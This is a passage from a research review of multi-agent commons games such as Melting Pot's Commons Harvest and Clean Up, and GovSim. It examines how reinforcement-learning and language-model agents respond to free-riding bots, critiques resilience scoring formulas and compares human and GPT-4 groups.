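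The agent may instead be retaliating, taking more because others took too much, even where its own restraint could still save the patch. A trained agent can retaliate without anything like anger. If greedy neighbours in training usually came back for the rest, the agent may have learned to strip patches whenever it saw others do so, and it would then do this even when the neighbours can't come back. Over-harvesting is a poor punishment because it takes apples from restrained teammates as well as the bots.

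The agent may also destroy more patches without any change in its policy. Suppose it eats the last apple in a patch on one in five of the occasions when it could. In self-play, it gets five such chances per episode and destroys one patch. If two bots then thin out the patches so that it gets 50 chances, it destroys ten.

### Whether to leave the last apple

Restraint can save a patch only if apples regrow before the next greedy player arrives. Suppose only the centre apple is left in a three-by-three patch. All eight empty spots are within distance 2 of it, so under Melting Pot's rules each has a 0.001 chance per step of growing an apple. The chance that at least one grows is about 0.008 per step, so a second apple takes about 125 steps on average. If nobody touches the patch, it is almost certain to grow within 1,000 steps, and certain to grow eventually if there is no time limit.

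Now suppose that a bot comes to eat the remaining apple with probability 0.01 per step. The chance that regrowth comes first is

0.008 / (0.008 + 0.01) ≈ 0.44

One bot that visits every 100 steps on average is therefore enough to turn a near-certainty into slightly worse than a coin toss.

A 44% chance may still justify leaving the last apple if the patch would yield many more. Suppose that after the second apple appears, five focal agents would eat nine more apples from the patch and share them equally. An agent that eats the last apple now gets 1. With no bot, and with teammates that also hold back, an agent that leaves it gets 9/5 = 1.8 apples on average. With the bot, that average drops to 0.44 × 1.8 ≈ 0.8. The bot therefore changes a self-interested agent's best reply from waiting to eating.

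The five agents as a group still do better by waiting. Eating the apple gives them 1 apple, while leaving it gives them 0.44 × 9 ≈ 4 on average. The group should eat it only if they expect fewer than 2.25 more apples from the patch (1/0.44). An agent that shares its rewards would therefore be right to leave the apple even though the bot will probably get it, and Melting Pot's score would go up if all five did so.

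These figures slightly overstate the benefit of restraint, because the bot keeps coming back after the second apple has grown. But regrowth also speeds up, because empty spots near two apples refill five times as fast as those near one.

Discounting during training also weakens the case for waiting. In both Melting Pot suites, and in the 2017 experiments by Perolat and colleagues, the learning algorithm discounts future rewards by 1% per step, which is mathematically the same as a 1% chance per step that the game ends. An agent trained this way therefore values a lone apple with no bot around as a perfectly patient agent would value it with the bot present. In the example, discounting alone lowers the value of waiting from 1.8 apples to 0.8 or less, so a self-interested agent would eat the last apple before any free-rider arrived.

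The result also depends on the patch and the version of the game. A two-by-two patch with one apple left has only three empty spots, and an apple regrows before the bot takes the last one in 23% of cases. Perolat and colleagues used much faster regrowth rates of 0.01 per step with one or two apples nearby, 0.05 with three or four, and 0.1 with more. Under those rules, an apple in the three-by-three patch would regrow soon enough in nearly 90% of cases. With the rate of 0.0025 that the meltingpot-pz port lists for the Open map, it would do so in about two-thirds of cases. Over-harvesting could therefore be the best reply to the same bot in one version and a mistake in another.

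### Evidence for each explanation

Evaluators could separate the three explanations by changing one thing at a time around a sparse patch.

Evaluators could start by removing the threat. After an agent has watched a bot strip several patches, they could put a wall between the bot and the patch where the agent is standing. If over-harvesting is a best reply to the danger of losing the apple, the agent should now leave the apple. If the agent is retaliating, it should eat the apple anyway. Its behaviour after the bots have left the game would give similar evidence.

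To test whether the agent's policy is unchanged, evaluators need a run without bots. Before the episode starts, they remove apples until most patches have one or two left. If the agent strips these patches as readily as it does next to bots, it is simply bad at handling sparse patches. This is a real possibility for agents that learned restraint in training, because their patches were usually well stocked and they had little practice with single apples.

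Evaluators can study these choices without waiting for an agent to make them, because a policy gives a probability for every action at each step. They could record an episode with a bot, edit the bot out of the images, and feed the edited sequence through the network. If the probability of stepping onto the last apple stays the same, the bot's presence made no difference to that choice. The edited images may look unlike anything in training, for instance because apples vanish with no bot there to eat them, so this method works best as a supplement to staged episodes.

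The time left in the episode needs to match too. With 87 steps left, there is only an even chance that a second apple will grow in the three-by-three patch alongside the lone one before the episode ends, even if no bot comes. Eating the lone apple near the end is sensible for any agent, so evaluators should leave the last 100 steps or so out of the comparison.

Counting only who eats the last apple in a patch can also lead researchers to blame the wrong player. Suppose a patch has four apples, a bot eats three and a focal agent eats the fourth. The focal agent destroyed the patch, but the bot had already cut the chance of regrowth at each nearby empty spot from 0.025 per step to 0.001. Researchers could assign responsibility more fairly by logging who ate each apple and how many were left at the time.

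### Scores on the Open map

In 2021, Leibo and colleagues tested sixteen players with two or six bots that over-harvest and zap. They used the Open map, which has no rooms to guard. The scores below are average apples per focal agent. Like the other 2021 results, they are mainly of historical interest.

| Test | A3C | OPRE | V-MPO | Prosocial A3C | Prosocial OPRE | Prosocial V-MPO | Exploiter | Random |
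|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no bots | 16.1 | 16.2 | 16.3 | 51.2 | 64.0 | 65.7 | – | 30.0 |
| 0: 14 focal agents, 2 bots | 16.1 | 16.1 | 16.2 | 16.4 | 23.7 | 24.5 | 16.1 | 10.1 |
| 1: 10 focal agents, 6 bots | 16.7 | 16.7 | 15.9 | 5.5 | 10.4 | 13.4 | 16.5 | 2.3 |
| Sixteen copies of one agent | 16.1 | 16.2 | 16.3 | 51.1 | 43.7 | 65.9 | – | 30.3 |

The self-interested agents scored about 16 with or without bots, because they ruined the resource on their own. Their steady score is therefore not evidence of robustness. Even without bots, they did worse than players that moved at random, which averaged 30.0.

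In self-play, the sixteen agents collected a total of 258 apples with A3C, 259 with OPRE and 261 with V-MPO. Three different algorithms are unlikely to produce such similar totals unless something outside the agents sets the limit. The most likely limit is the number of apples on the board at the start, which the agents ate before much could grow back. Random agents collected 480 because they were too slow to empty the patches. The agents that Perolat and colleagues trained also collected less once they became efficient.

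The exploiter did no better, with 16.1 apples alongside two bots and 16.5 alongside six. As in Clean Up, training with the bots had not removed the dilemma among copies of the exploiter.

Only the prosocial groups had kept a living stock, and they lost most of it when bots joined. With two bots among the sixteen players, prosocial V-MPO's score fell from 65.7 to 24.5, prosocial OPRE's from 64.0 to 23.7 and prosocial A3C's from 51.2 to 16.4. With six bots, the scores fell to 13.4, 10.4 and 5.5, and every prosocial group scored below its self-interested counterpart, though the difference for V-MPO was small (13.4 against 15.9).

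The drop in the prosocial agents' scores is not evidence that they changed their behaviour and started to over-harvest too, because a policy that never changes can lose as much. The random agent ignores everything it sees, so it can't respond to the bots, yet its score fell by 66% with two bots and by 92% with six. The prosocial groups' scores fell by 63% to 68% with two bots and by 80% to 89% with six.

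The average scores don't rule out over-harvesting in turn either. Random agents lose apples partly because they are slow, and the prosocial agents were much better harvesters. A prosocial group could have held back at first, then over-harvested too, and ended up with the same average. The bots also zap focal agents, so some of the loss may come from those agents being out of the game rather than from empty patches.

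Differences between members of a trained group, which mattered in Clean Up, are less likely to explain the results here. When copies of a single agent filled all sixteen places, prosocial V-MPO and A3C scored the same as in ordinary self-play. The members of those groups were all restrained, so it didn't matter which ones the evaluators drew. Prosocial OPRE's score, however, fell from 64.0 to 43.7, so some of its members were probably greedier than others.

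The two-bot results also show that restraint can still increase the harvest when some players free-ride. The fourteen prosocial V-MPO agents collected 343 apples, not counting what the bots ate. That is 82 more than all sixteen self-interested V-MPO agents collected in self-play, so at least some apples must have grown back before the patches were lost. With six bots, the ten prosocial agents held back while other players ate, and collected 134 apples, or 13.4 each, which is less than an equal share of a board stripped at the start.

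In that setting, a group of self-interested agents that harvested greedily scored higher than a group of restrained agents. The groups also differed in other ways, including how readily they zapped, so the higher score does not show that the restrained agents should have grabbed too. The results also don't show what agents could achieve if they harvested with restraint and kept the bots away.

### The number of free-riders

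For prosocial V-MPO, the first two bots did far more damage than the next four. With two bots, each focal agent collected 41.2 fewer apples than in self-play, or 20.6 fewer per bot. Going from two bots to six lowered the score by another 11.1 apples, or 2.8 per bot. The tests cover only self-play without bots and two numbers of bots, so they can't show whether the commons collapses once free-riders pass some threshold. The whole drop might come with the first bot or with the second, or the score might decline smoothly and level off as it approaches what agents can get from a stripped board.

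An average can also hide differences between episodes. A mean score of 24.5 apples per agent could arise if the patches survived in about one episode in six, with 65.7 apples per agent, and collapsed early in the others, with 16. It could also come from a partial loss in every episode. Only the first pattern would suggest that two bots bring the group close to a tipping point. Evaluators would need the spread of scores and the number of surviving patches to tell which pattern occurred.

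Going from two bots to six also removes four prosocial agents. As in Clean Up, runs with idle players in place of the extra bots would separate the effect of adding bots from the effect of removing prosocial agents.

The last-apple calculation gives some idea of what shape to expect. If each bot visits the three-by-three patch with probability 0.01 per step, the chance that regrowth comes first falls to 29% with two bots and 12% with six. This is a gradual decline. The decision to leave the apple or eat it, however, is all or nothing. A group that expects W more apples from a patch should leave the last one as long as the number of bots is below

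0.8 × (W − 1)

If a patch would yield three more apples, the group should give up on it when there are two bots. If it would yield five more, the group should give up at four bots, and if nine, at seven. Each patch therefore has its own threshold, but a board with many kinds of patch would decline gradually as the number of bots rises.

The map's design can also create a threshold. Perolat and colleagues designed their larger map so that one agent can't remove all the apples, but several harvesting together can do so fairly easily. A single free-rider there would do limited harm, while a few could destroy the resource. Their comparison of agents that zap with agents that don't also has a turning point. Early in training, each additional non-zapper lowered everybody's returns. Late in training, once more than five of the twelve players were non-zappers, each additional one raised the zappers'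 returns and lowered those of the other non-zappers. Measurements at two points could easily have missed such a change.

The 2022 suite doesn't fill the gap, because both of its Open scenarios have two bots. Agapiou and colleagues report that prosocial agents did best on this map. But they averaged scores from a scenario in which the bots zap and one in which they don't, and rescaled them, so the result can't be plotted directly on the same curve as the 2021 scores. A proper test would keep the map and the type of bot fixed and test every number of bots from zero to six.

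Experiments with people suggest that whether a shared resource lasts depends on the resource itself as well as the make-up of the group. *The Social and Ecological Determinants of Common Pool Resource Sustainability* describes a model in which people deplete the resource at low growth rates, but face no dilemma if it regrows fast enough, because preserving it indefinitely is then in their own interest. In the laboratory, the researchers measured how willing each participant was to follow a costly rule before the game began. Even with favourable growth, the resource lasted only in groups with enough rule-followers.

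Timilsina, Kotani and Kamijo (2017), in *Sustainability of common pool resources*, found something similar in field experiments in Nepal. Groups with more prosocial members preserved the resource better, and people in cities, where fewer participants were prosocial, depleted it faster than people in rural areas. Neither result gives a figure that would apply to sixteen agents on a grid.

### A few bad actors or a difficult lesson

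People who play resource games repeatedly tend to harvest less sustainably over time. One explanation is that a few bad actors over-harvest and the others respond by over-harvesting too. Another is that people find it hard to learn how the resource and the other players behave, and would fail even if everyone else were willing to cooperate.

*Individuals struggle to learn to sustain a common pool resource*, a 2025 preprint, tests the second explanation by removing the bad actors. Each of 351 participants played three games in a row with three computer partners. As a group, the partners played tit-for-tat, cooperating if the participant cooperated and defecting if the participant defected. Participants played for money in one experiment and for raffle tickets in the other. In both, sustaining the resource gave every player the most in the long run.

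By the third game, only 32 participants (9.12%) were using the resource sustainably. A resource can therefore decline without bad actors. The preprint attributes the failure mainly to the difficulty of learning how the resource and the partners behave. The version published in April 2026, *How experience affects sustainable behavior when sharing a common pool resource*, makes the weaker claim that this difficulty is "partially" responsible.

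The caution seems right, because tit-for-tat partners also retaliate. A participant who takes too much early on, perhaps to see what happens, will soon have three partners who also take too much. The participant may mistake them for bad actors, although they are responding to the participant's own harvest. Some people may then have retaliated in turn, and others may have decided that restraint was pointless. The experiment also can't show how much harm real bad actors would have done, since it has no condition with partners that always over-harvest.

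Other studies support the idea that understanding the resource is a separate problem from being willing to cooperate:

- Schill, Wijermans and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperation Is Not Enough*, built a computer model based on experiments in which even cooperative groups sometimes harvested too much, or too little. They argue that groups also need ecological knowledge.
- Spencer, Bonfrisco and Russell (2025), in *Appropriation behaviour predicted by environmental uncertainty, but not social uncertainty*, studied 83 pairs of people. How much the players took depended on uncertainty about the resource, and uncertainty about the other player did not predict it.
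- Jusup, Maciel-Cardoso and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioural patterns behind the demise of the commons across different cultures*, had groups in China and Spain harvest a virtual forest. Only 2 of the 31 groups settled on the largest harvest that the forest could sustain.

Over-harvesting by others and poor understanding of the resource can also reinforce each other. *Social dynamics interfere with learning how to manage resources* starts from the hypothesis that people's ability to learn about a resource depends on how others are harvesting it. In Commons Harvest, for example, a player that leaves an apple and returns to a full patch learns something about regrowth, but if it returns to bare ground, it can't tell whether the apples failed to grow or another player ate them.

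Unlike these participants, the trained agents have had a billion steps of practice, and the prosocial groups had clearly learned to keep patches alive when playing among themselves. But they may never have learned to restore a patch that is down to one or two apples. If so, a bad result alongside greedy bots would have something in common with the human failures, even though the bots caused the shortage.

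The human experiment also suggests a test missing from the 2022 Open scenarios, where all the bots over-harvest. Evaluators could start the episode with sparse patches and add puppet bots that leave the last apple in every patch as long as the focal agents do. If the focal agents still took every apple, they could not be responding to over-harvesting by the bots, unless they had triggered it by over-harvesting first.

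## Adapting during play: temporary bots, language-model agents and people

An agent can behave differently among free-riders while following the same rule. Suppose a trained agent always eats from patches with at least four apples and walks past the rest. When bots thin out the patches, the agent eats less and walks more, but only because fewer patches have four apples. It adapts to the bots themselves if, after seeing them strip other patches, it treats a patch with the same number of apples differently.

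Bots that leave partway through an episode make this easier to test. Evaluators can let two bots harvest from step 100 to step 150, remove them, and watch what the agents do next. For comparison, they can run an episode without bots in which the game software removes the same apples at the same steps. An agent that responds only to the shortage will harvest the same way in both episodes, so one that harvests differently is responding to how the shortage came about.

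An agent needs a memory to act on what happened earlier. Some trained agents have one in their neural network. A language model's weights also stay fixed during play, but an agent built on it can keep its memory as text. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo and colleagues send the model a message at every step with the agent's current view, the rules it has established so far, where it last saw each of the other players and what they were doing, and the agent's notes to itself. An agent could note that one player never cleans and reread the note on later steps.

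### Bots that come and go

*Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues, 2024) tested temporary bots on the Open map of Commons Harvest. Two over-harvesting bots entered at step 100 and stayed for 25, 50 or 75 steps.

The researchers tried this with two kinds of agent. The first kind trained by reinforcement learning for 1.28 million steps, with each agent rewarded for the apples it ate. The second kind used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, and had no training on the game. Software turned each GPT-4 agent's view into text, and separate prompts handled its memory, planning, reflection and choice of action. These agents took turns, so the researchers counted time in rounds. The bots arrived in round 10 and stayed for 5, 10 or 15 rounds.

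The group's resilience score fell as the bots stayed longer with both kinds of agent, but it was higher with the GPT-4 agents at all three durations. The researchers also plotted the number of apples on the board, averaged over five episodes. With the trained agents, this number kept changing at the same rate after the bots left, which the researchers took to mean that the agents went on harvesting as before. With the GPT-4 agents, the rate changed once the bots left, and the curve moved back towards the one for episodes without bots. The researchers suggest that these agents may have adapted their strategies to the bots' behaviour.

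Apple counts are weak evidence for this, because they combine three things:

change in apples = regrowth − apples eaten by agents − apples eaten by bots

Suppose one apple grows per step, the agents eat one and the bots eat one. The board loses an apple per step while the bots are there and holds steady after they leave, even though the agents behave the same way throughout. We would therefore expect the change seen with GPT-4 even if the agents ignored the bots. The steady rate seen with the trained agents is also ambiguous. The loss of apples should slow when greedy bots leave, unless regrowth has slowed by about as much or the agents have started to eat more. Counting the apples the agents ate would settle both cases.

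The two kinds of agent also faced different tests, because the bots moved only half the time in the GPT-4 rounds and so could do less damage. The trained agents practiced for less than a seven-hundredth of the billion steps that Leibo and colleagues gave theirs. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues describe their networks as feedforward, meaning the output depends only on the current input. An agent with such a network can't remember the bots after they leave. It can react to the emptier board, but it would treat any equally empty board the same way.

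In the same study, when the software removed apples and no bots appeared, the trained agents were usually more resilient than the GPT-4 agents, which harvested quickly and eventually lost every tree (researchers who use language models often call a patch of apples a tree). The reversal from the tests with bots could mean that GPT-4 copes better with disruptive players than with disruptions to the environment. The slower bots or the way the researchers calculated the score could also explain it.

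### How the resilience score works

The score compares an episode that has a disruption with episodes that have none. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues calculate it for four measures of the group's welfare:

- the number of apples on the board per agent
- the number of living trees per agent
- how equally the agents have shared the apples so far
- a hunger index, based on how long agents go without eating.

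For each measure, higher values have to mean greater welfare, so hunger must count in reverse. The score for one measure is

J = (t_i + F·Δt_f + G·Δt_r) / (t_i + Δt_f + Δt_r)

Here t_i is the step at which the disruption begins. Δt_f is the time from t_i to the measure's lowest point, and Δt_r is the time from that point to the end of the recovery period. F is the total of the measure over the decline, divided by its total over the same steps without the disruption. G is the same ratio for the recovery period. If the bots make no difference, F, G and J all equal 1.

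Suppose bots arrive at step 100. Over the next 50 steps the group has 80% of the apples it would otherwise have had, and over the following 100 steps it has 50%. Then F is 0.8, G is 0.5 and

J = (100 + 40 + 50) / 250 = 0.76

If the bots arrive at step 200 and do exactly the same damage, J is 290/350, or 0.83. The reason is easier to see if the formula is rearranged:

J = 1 − [(1 − F)·Δt_f + (1 − G)·Δt_r] / (t_i + Δt_f + Δt_r)

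The numerator is the damage, which is 60 in both cases. The denominator is the time from the start of the episode to the end of the recovery period. Steps before the bots arrive count as perfect performance, so the same damage lowers the score less when the bots arrive later. A group that lost everything at step 900 of a 1,000-step episode would still score 0.9.

J also depends on the recovery period the evaluators choose. If the group in the example never gets back above 50% and the recovery period is 400 steps instead of 100, J falls from 0.76 to 0.62.

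In the bot experiments, the bots always arrived at the same point, so timing doesn't distort the comparison between short and long visits. It is a bigger problem when an episode has several disruptions, as some of the apple-removal tests did. For two disruptions with scores J₁ and J₂, the researchers combine them as

[(J₁ + J₂) / 2] × [1 + (J₂ − J₁)]

The second factor gives a bonus to groups that cope better the second time. But if t_i counts from the start of the episode, identical damage at steps 100 and 300 gives scores of 0.76 and 0.87, and a combined score of 0.90. The group appears to have learned from the first disruption, although the only difference is that the second came later. In one of these tests, the trained agents scored higher with three mild removals than with two. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues attribute this to the bonus for improvement, but part of the improvement could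 be due to timing.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four measures' scores, which gives extra weight to low scores. Three scores of 0.9 and one of 0.3 have an ordinary average of 0.75 but a harmonic mean of 0.6. A group therefore can't make up for losing its trees by sharing the last apples equally.

Two later papers by members of the same team give a different formula for F and G. It adds up the ratios from each step without dividing by the number of steps. As printed, it would give an undamaged group in the first example a score of 50.4 instead of 1. The published scores are close to 1 or below it, so the researchers presumably used averages.

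One of those papers, *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano, 2026), compared ordinary self-interested agents with agents whose rewards also encouraged resilience. Four agents played on a 16-by-16 board, and the software removed apples during the episode. The ordinary agents ate the last apple on the board in 25 of 50 episodes, against 6 of 50 for the others. In this case, counting these collapses separated the groups better than the average resilience scores did, since the difference between the scores (0.81 and 0.89) was not statistically significant.

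The same researchers found that some groups earned high resilience scores by hardly eating. One of the measures in the 2026 paper is the number of apples on the board, which stays high when a group barely harvests. They therefore chose between training methods using reward and last apples eaten as well as resilience.

None of the disruptions in the 2026 paper involved a free-rider. The closest was an agent that moved at random for 150 steps in a two-player version of the game. The paper also notes that evaluators have to know when a disruption began, which is easy when they schedule it themselves but might not be outside a simulation.

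### Groups that over-harvest anyway

The score can also overrate a group that would have ruined the resource even without bots. Suppose a restrained group keeps six trees alive when it plays alone and three when bots join, while a greedy group keeps only one in either case. Relative to its own baseline, the restrained group keeps half of its trees and the greedy group keeps all of them. The greedy group therefore appears perfectly resilient, even though it has a third as many trees when bots are present. It resembles the self-interested agents on the Open map in 2021, whose returns barely changed when bots joined. The ratio is undefined if a group has no trees left in its baseline.

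This may have affected the comparison between GPT-4 and the trained agents. Agents that strip the board quickly lose little, relative to their own baseline, when two slow bots also harvest for 15 rounds. But the trained agents were self-interested and could have been over-harvesting too, so the bias might favour either kind of agent. Comparing how many trees each group kept alive without bots would show which kind it favoured.

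Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues changed their method a year later, when they compared people and language-model agents in *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025). They note that groups with different baselines can't be compared fairly by measuring each against its own, so they replaced the four groups' baselines with a shared one. To calculate it for each welfare measure, they averaged each group's curve over five episodes, took the median of that curve over time, and then took the median of the four results.

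Suppose the four medians for living trees are 5, 5, 2 and 1, so the shared baseline is 3.5 trees. A group that keeps four trees during a disruption gets a ratio of 1.14, and a group that keeps one gets 0.29, regardless of how many trees either group had before the disruption.

A shared baseline prevents greedy groups from looking resilient, but a group can then score low either because it withstands disruption badly or because it never managed the resource well. The baseline also depends on which groups are in the study, and a single number can't reflect the normal decline of apples over an episode. Reporting the raw number of trees with and without the bots, alongside either version of the score, would avoid most of these problems.

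### Language-model agents and aggressive bots

A free-rider that stays for the whole episode gives the other players more time to notice it and respond. Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?*, put language-model agents on a Commons Harvest board with two trained bots that over-harvest and zap. The bots came from the first Open scenario of the 2022 Melting Pot suite. The paper's description of the experiment and its results has two language-model agents playing with the bots, but an illustration shows three.

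GPT-4 chose the agents' actions, and GPT-3.5 did most of the planning and reflection. On each turn, an agent could go to a position, explore, stay put or immobilise a named player, and software carried out the individual moves. A hit removed the target for five steps. The agents were told how apples regrow and that an emptied patch stays empty, but not about the bots or the best way to play. The bots made one move for every two by an agent.

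Over ten runs, the bots earned more on average than the agents, even at half speed. The bots took every apple in sight, while the agents explored more. The bots' rewards levelled off earlier, once trees became scarce. In half of the runs, at least one agent did better than one of the bots. Mosquera and colleagues found that in those runs the agents located trees more easily and tended to attack players taking apples from the same tree.

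The bots fired almost five times as often as the agents, but the agents' shots were more than twice as likely to hit. Bots fired more when they saw no apples, sometimes at nothing. The agents attacked bots and fellow agents alike when either was eating from their tree, so their better aim doesn't mean they had identified the free-riders. Their attacks look more like competition for apples than punishment of over-harvesting. Mosquera and colleagues conclude that the agents should have worked out from the bots' behaviour that they had to attack the bots to save the trees, but did not.

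It is also unclear whether the agents themselves held back. According to the paper's text, they ate the last apple on a tree more often than the bots did, but according to the graph's caption, they did so less often.

The agents were much more selective in their attacks when they were told who the free-rider was. In another experiment, the researchers instructed one of the three players, Pedro, to be selfish. They told all three at the start that Pedro was entirely selfish and that his harvesting put the trees at risk. The other two aimed 86% of their attacks at him, compared with the 50% expected if each had chosen between its two possible targets at random.

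This suggests that the agents could respond to a known free-rider but had trouble identifying one. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of Pedro's reputation from that of his conduct, since a greedy player spends more time near apples and is more likely to get in someone's way. Evaluators could test this by telling the agents that a restrained player is selfish. If the agents attacked that player just as often, they would be relying on what they had heard rather than what they saw.

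In groups without bots, agents told to cooperate zapped others least and earned least. Agents given no instructions about character earned most, and agents told to be selfish earned an amount in between. The instructions made little difference to how often agents moved towards the last apple of a tree. Mosquera and colleagues think the models equated cooperation with not attacking. If so, telling agents to cooperate could leave them more exposed to free-riders without making them better at conserving apples.

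### People and a persistent over-harvester

People come to the game with experience of others who take too much. In the 2025 comparison, Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues had groups of people and groups of GPT-4 agents play Commons Harvest with one trained bot that over-harvested throughout the episode. The board had six trees and room for 64 apples. The software also removed apples one, two or three times per episode. Each removal took each apple with a probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, but spared trees with only one apple left. Every group played all nine combinations in order from mildest to harshest.

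The people controlled their characters by keyboard over a remote connection and, like the agents, saw only part of the board. The researchers asked them to collect as many apples as possible and told them that a tree disappears for good when somebody takes its last apple. In half of the conditions, people could send 10-second voice messages and the GPT-4 agents could send up to 50 words of text per step. After each scenario, the GPT-4 agents answered 20 questions about what had happened and used the lessons in the next one.

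People had higher resilience scores than the GPT-4 agents throughout, and their scores stayed high as the removals got worse. Communication helped people only a little. When the GPT-4 agents couldn't communicate, their scores fell sharply in the harsher scenarios. When they could, their scores held up well in several intermediate scenarios and dropped mainly when removals were both frequent and severe.

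Consistent with these scores, people left more apples and trees than the GPT-4 agents did, even though both ate at similar rates. The researchers think that people avoided taking the last apple on a tree, while the agents tended to take it. The GPT-4 groups emptied the board before step 250, so only people went on to a second set of games, which lasted 1,000 steps and had slower regrowth. By then the board was down to about a quarter of its apples and 60% of its trees. About 16 apples remained on three or four trees, so people were leaving well over one apple per tree on average.

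This result is better than that of the human experiment with tit-for-tat partners, where only 9% of participants were using the resource sustainably by the third game. One likely reason is that these players knew the crucial rule from the start and didn't have to discover it by killing trees.

How people dealt with the bot is less certain. When they could talk, apples were shared slightly less equally, and the researchers suggest that players were keeping the bot away from the trees. That would lower equality. If four people and a bot each eat 10 apples, equality is 1, and if the bot gets none while the people still share equally, it falls to 0.8. But equality would also fall if some people took more than others. A count of zaps aimed at the bot would be better evidence.

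People's messages to each other give only modest support for organised exclusion. Most messages from both people and GPT-4 agents shared information about the board. People asked more questions, while the agents more often said what they were about to do. Both groups rarely proposed a collective strategy or tried to reach agreement.

The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of adaptation. The bot was present in every scenario, so the differences between the nine scores reflect the apple removals, not the free-riding. The order was also fixed, so experience and difficulty increased together. People's scores may have stayed steady because they learned a good deal, which made up for the harsher conditions. The GPT-4 agents' lessons may have helped even though their scores fell, because the scores might have fallen further without them. Playing the scenarios in random order would help separate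 the effects of experience and difficulty in both groups.

GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its failures in all three studies are a poor guide to newer models. Guo and colleagues tested a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and their results also suggest trouble with harvesting. When it played alongside less cooperative models, it kept cleaning the river but stopped leaving apples to regrow.

### A greedy newcomer at the lake

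GovSim, a text-based simulation, removes the difficulties of moving, aiming and seeing only part of a board. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), five language-model agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Every month each agent privately chooses its catch, everyone learns what the others took, and the group talks. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the lake has collapsed. The simulation runs for 12 months and has mathematically equivalent versions about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river.

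Each agent can take 10 tons a month from a full lake indefinitely. If four agents take 10 tons and a fifth takes 40, only 20 tons are left, which double to 40. The five can then take only 20 tons in total without shrinking the stock further.

To test a group's norms, Piatti and colleagues let four agents play together for three months and then added a newcomer. They told the newcomer to make money, take risks and not care whether any fish were left. They ran each version five times with GPT-4o, the most successful model they tested.

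| Version | Runs lasting 12 months, no newcomer | Runs lasting 12 months, newcomer | Average months survived, no newcomer | Average months survived, newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing | 100% | 100% | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Pasture | 20% | 0% | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| River | 40% | 0% | 9.2 | 3.4 |

Across the three versions, survival fell from 53% of runs to 33%. The lake survived every time. The pasture and the river often collapsed even without a newcomer, and when one joined, they collapsed soon afterward, leaving the others little time to respond.

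The newcomer may not have reduced the catch from the lake. Piatti and colleagues report an average of 81 tons per agent with the newcomer and 109 without, but the 109 matches their results for a different model, GPT-4-turbo. GPT-4o averaged 71 tons without a newcomer, well below the possible 120. Its groups had been fishing less than the lake could support, so a greedier member could take more without exceeding that limit.

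Agents in GovSim can't zap anyone, but they can try to persuade. In one recorded conversation, a newcomer called Luke takes 40 of the 80 tons caught that month. Another agent points out the problem and asks him to adjust, and Luke agrees to discuss a more balanced plan. In the run that Piatti and colleagues plot as an example of success, the newcomer cuts its catch after a greedy first month. Unlike a Melting Pot bot, which would have kept fishing, the free-rider here is a language model that responds to what the others say, so survival may depend as much on how easily it is persuaded as on how the group adapts.

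*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) extends the simulation beyond persuasion by letting agents propose laws as short computer programs and vote on them. A law can fine members for catching too much or expel them. The laws helped groups survive when fish were plentiful, but not when there were too few to keep all five agents alive. In that case, agents proposed laws that would have saved the group by removing members, then voted against those laws. A group that can expel a free-rider may also choose not to, although the experiment concerned members the lake couldn't feed, not members that took too much.

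## Training agents to withstand free-riders

Neither of the usual ways of training prepares agents well for free-riders. Self-interested agents strip the commons or leave the river dirty even without bots, and prosocial agents, which share their rewards, lose most of their harvest once greedy bots join. Researchers have tried several other ways to train cooperators, but most of the experiments tested them with free-riders that were still learning and could change their behavior. That is an easier test than playing with bots that never cooperate.

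### What prosocial training gains and loses

Across the 2021 suite, prosocial agents did worse on average than self-interested ones. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to both the difficulty of learning from a shared reward and the agents' vulnerability to exploitation. In Clean Up, however, only the prosocial agents learned to clean.

Agapiou and colleagues found the same trade-off in 2022. Prosocial agents scored lower on average but higher in Clean Up, on the Open and Partnership maps of Commons Harvest, and in versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt, two classic games about trusting a partner. The average covers more than 50 games, so it is a poor guide to performance in Clean Up and Commons Harvest.

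Exploitable groups can still do well. Even after their losses to free-riders, the prosocial groups of 2021 scored higher than the self-interested ones in Clean Up, and also on the Open map when there were only two greedy bots.

Leibo and colleagues found that bots earned more on average beside prosocial agents than beside self-interested ones, which fits the idea that prosocial agents are easy to exploit. But those figures don't cover the Clean Up free-rider test, and a bot may also earn more because it has a better partner. Leibo and colleagues conclude that agents need to balance selfishness and prosociality according to the situation.

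### Why practice against the bots isn't enough

Even agents that train with the free-riders can fail against them. Melting Pot's exploiters train this way, and they still do no better than random agents in Clean Up's free-rider scenario.

Suppose that a spell of cleaning makes an agent miss 5 apples it could have eaten, and makes 21 more apples grow. If all seven players eat equal shares, the cleaner gets 3 of them and ends up 2 apples worse off, while the four focal agents together get 12 and gain 7 as a group. More practice against the bots doesn't change these numbers, so an agent that learns only from its own apples will learn not to clean. It may also never find out that cleaning makes apples grow, since a lone cleaner can't bring the pollution down.

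Practice worked much better on the Partnership map of Commons Harvest, where the exploiter collected far more than any other group when placed alongside twelve over-harvesters. Unlike in Clean Up, two agents there can hold a room and keep most of what they save, so restraint benefits even a selfish agent.

### The 2023 contest

A 2023 NeurIPS contest attracted over 600 participants in more than 100 teams, according to *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024). Entrants submitted agents for four games: Clean Up, the berry-planting game *Allelopathic Harvest*, an eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma, and *Territory: Rooms*, where players claim walls by painting them. Commons Harvest was not included, so the contest provides no evidence about over-harvesting.

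The organisers ran it in three stages:

1. **Development.** Teams could see 22 public scenarios, including details of the bots, and use them however they liked. Nine were Clean Up scenarios, and one of those was the scenario with three free-riders.
2. **Practice.** For ten days, teams received scores on 12 hidden scenarios and could adjust their agents in response.
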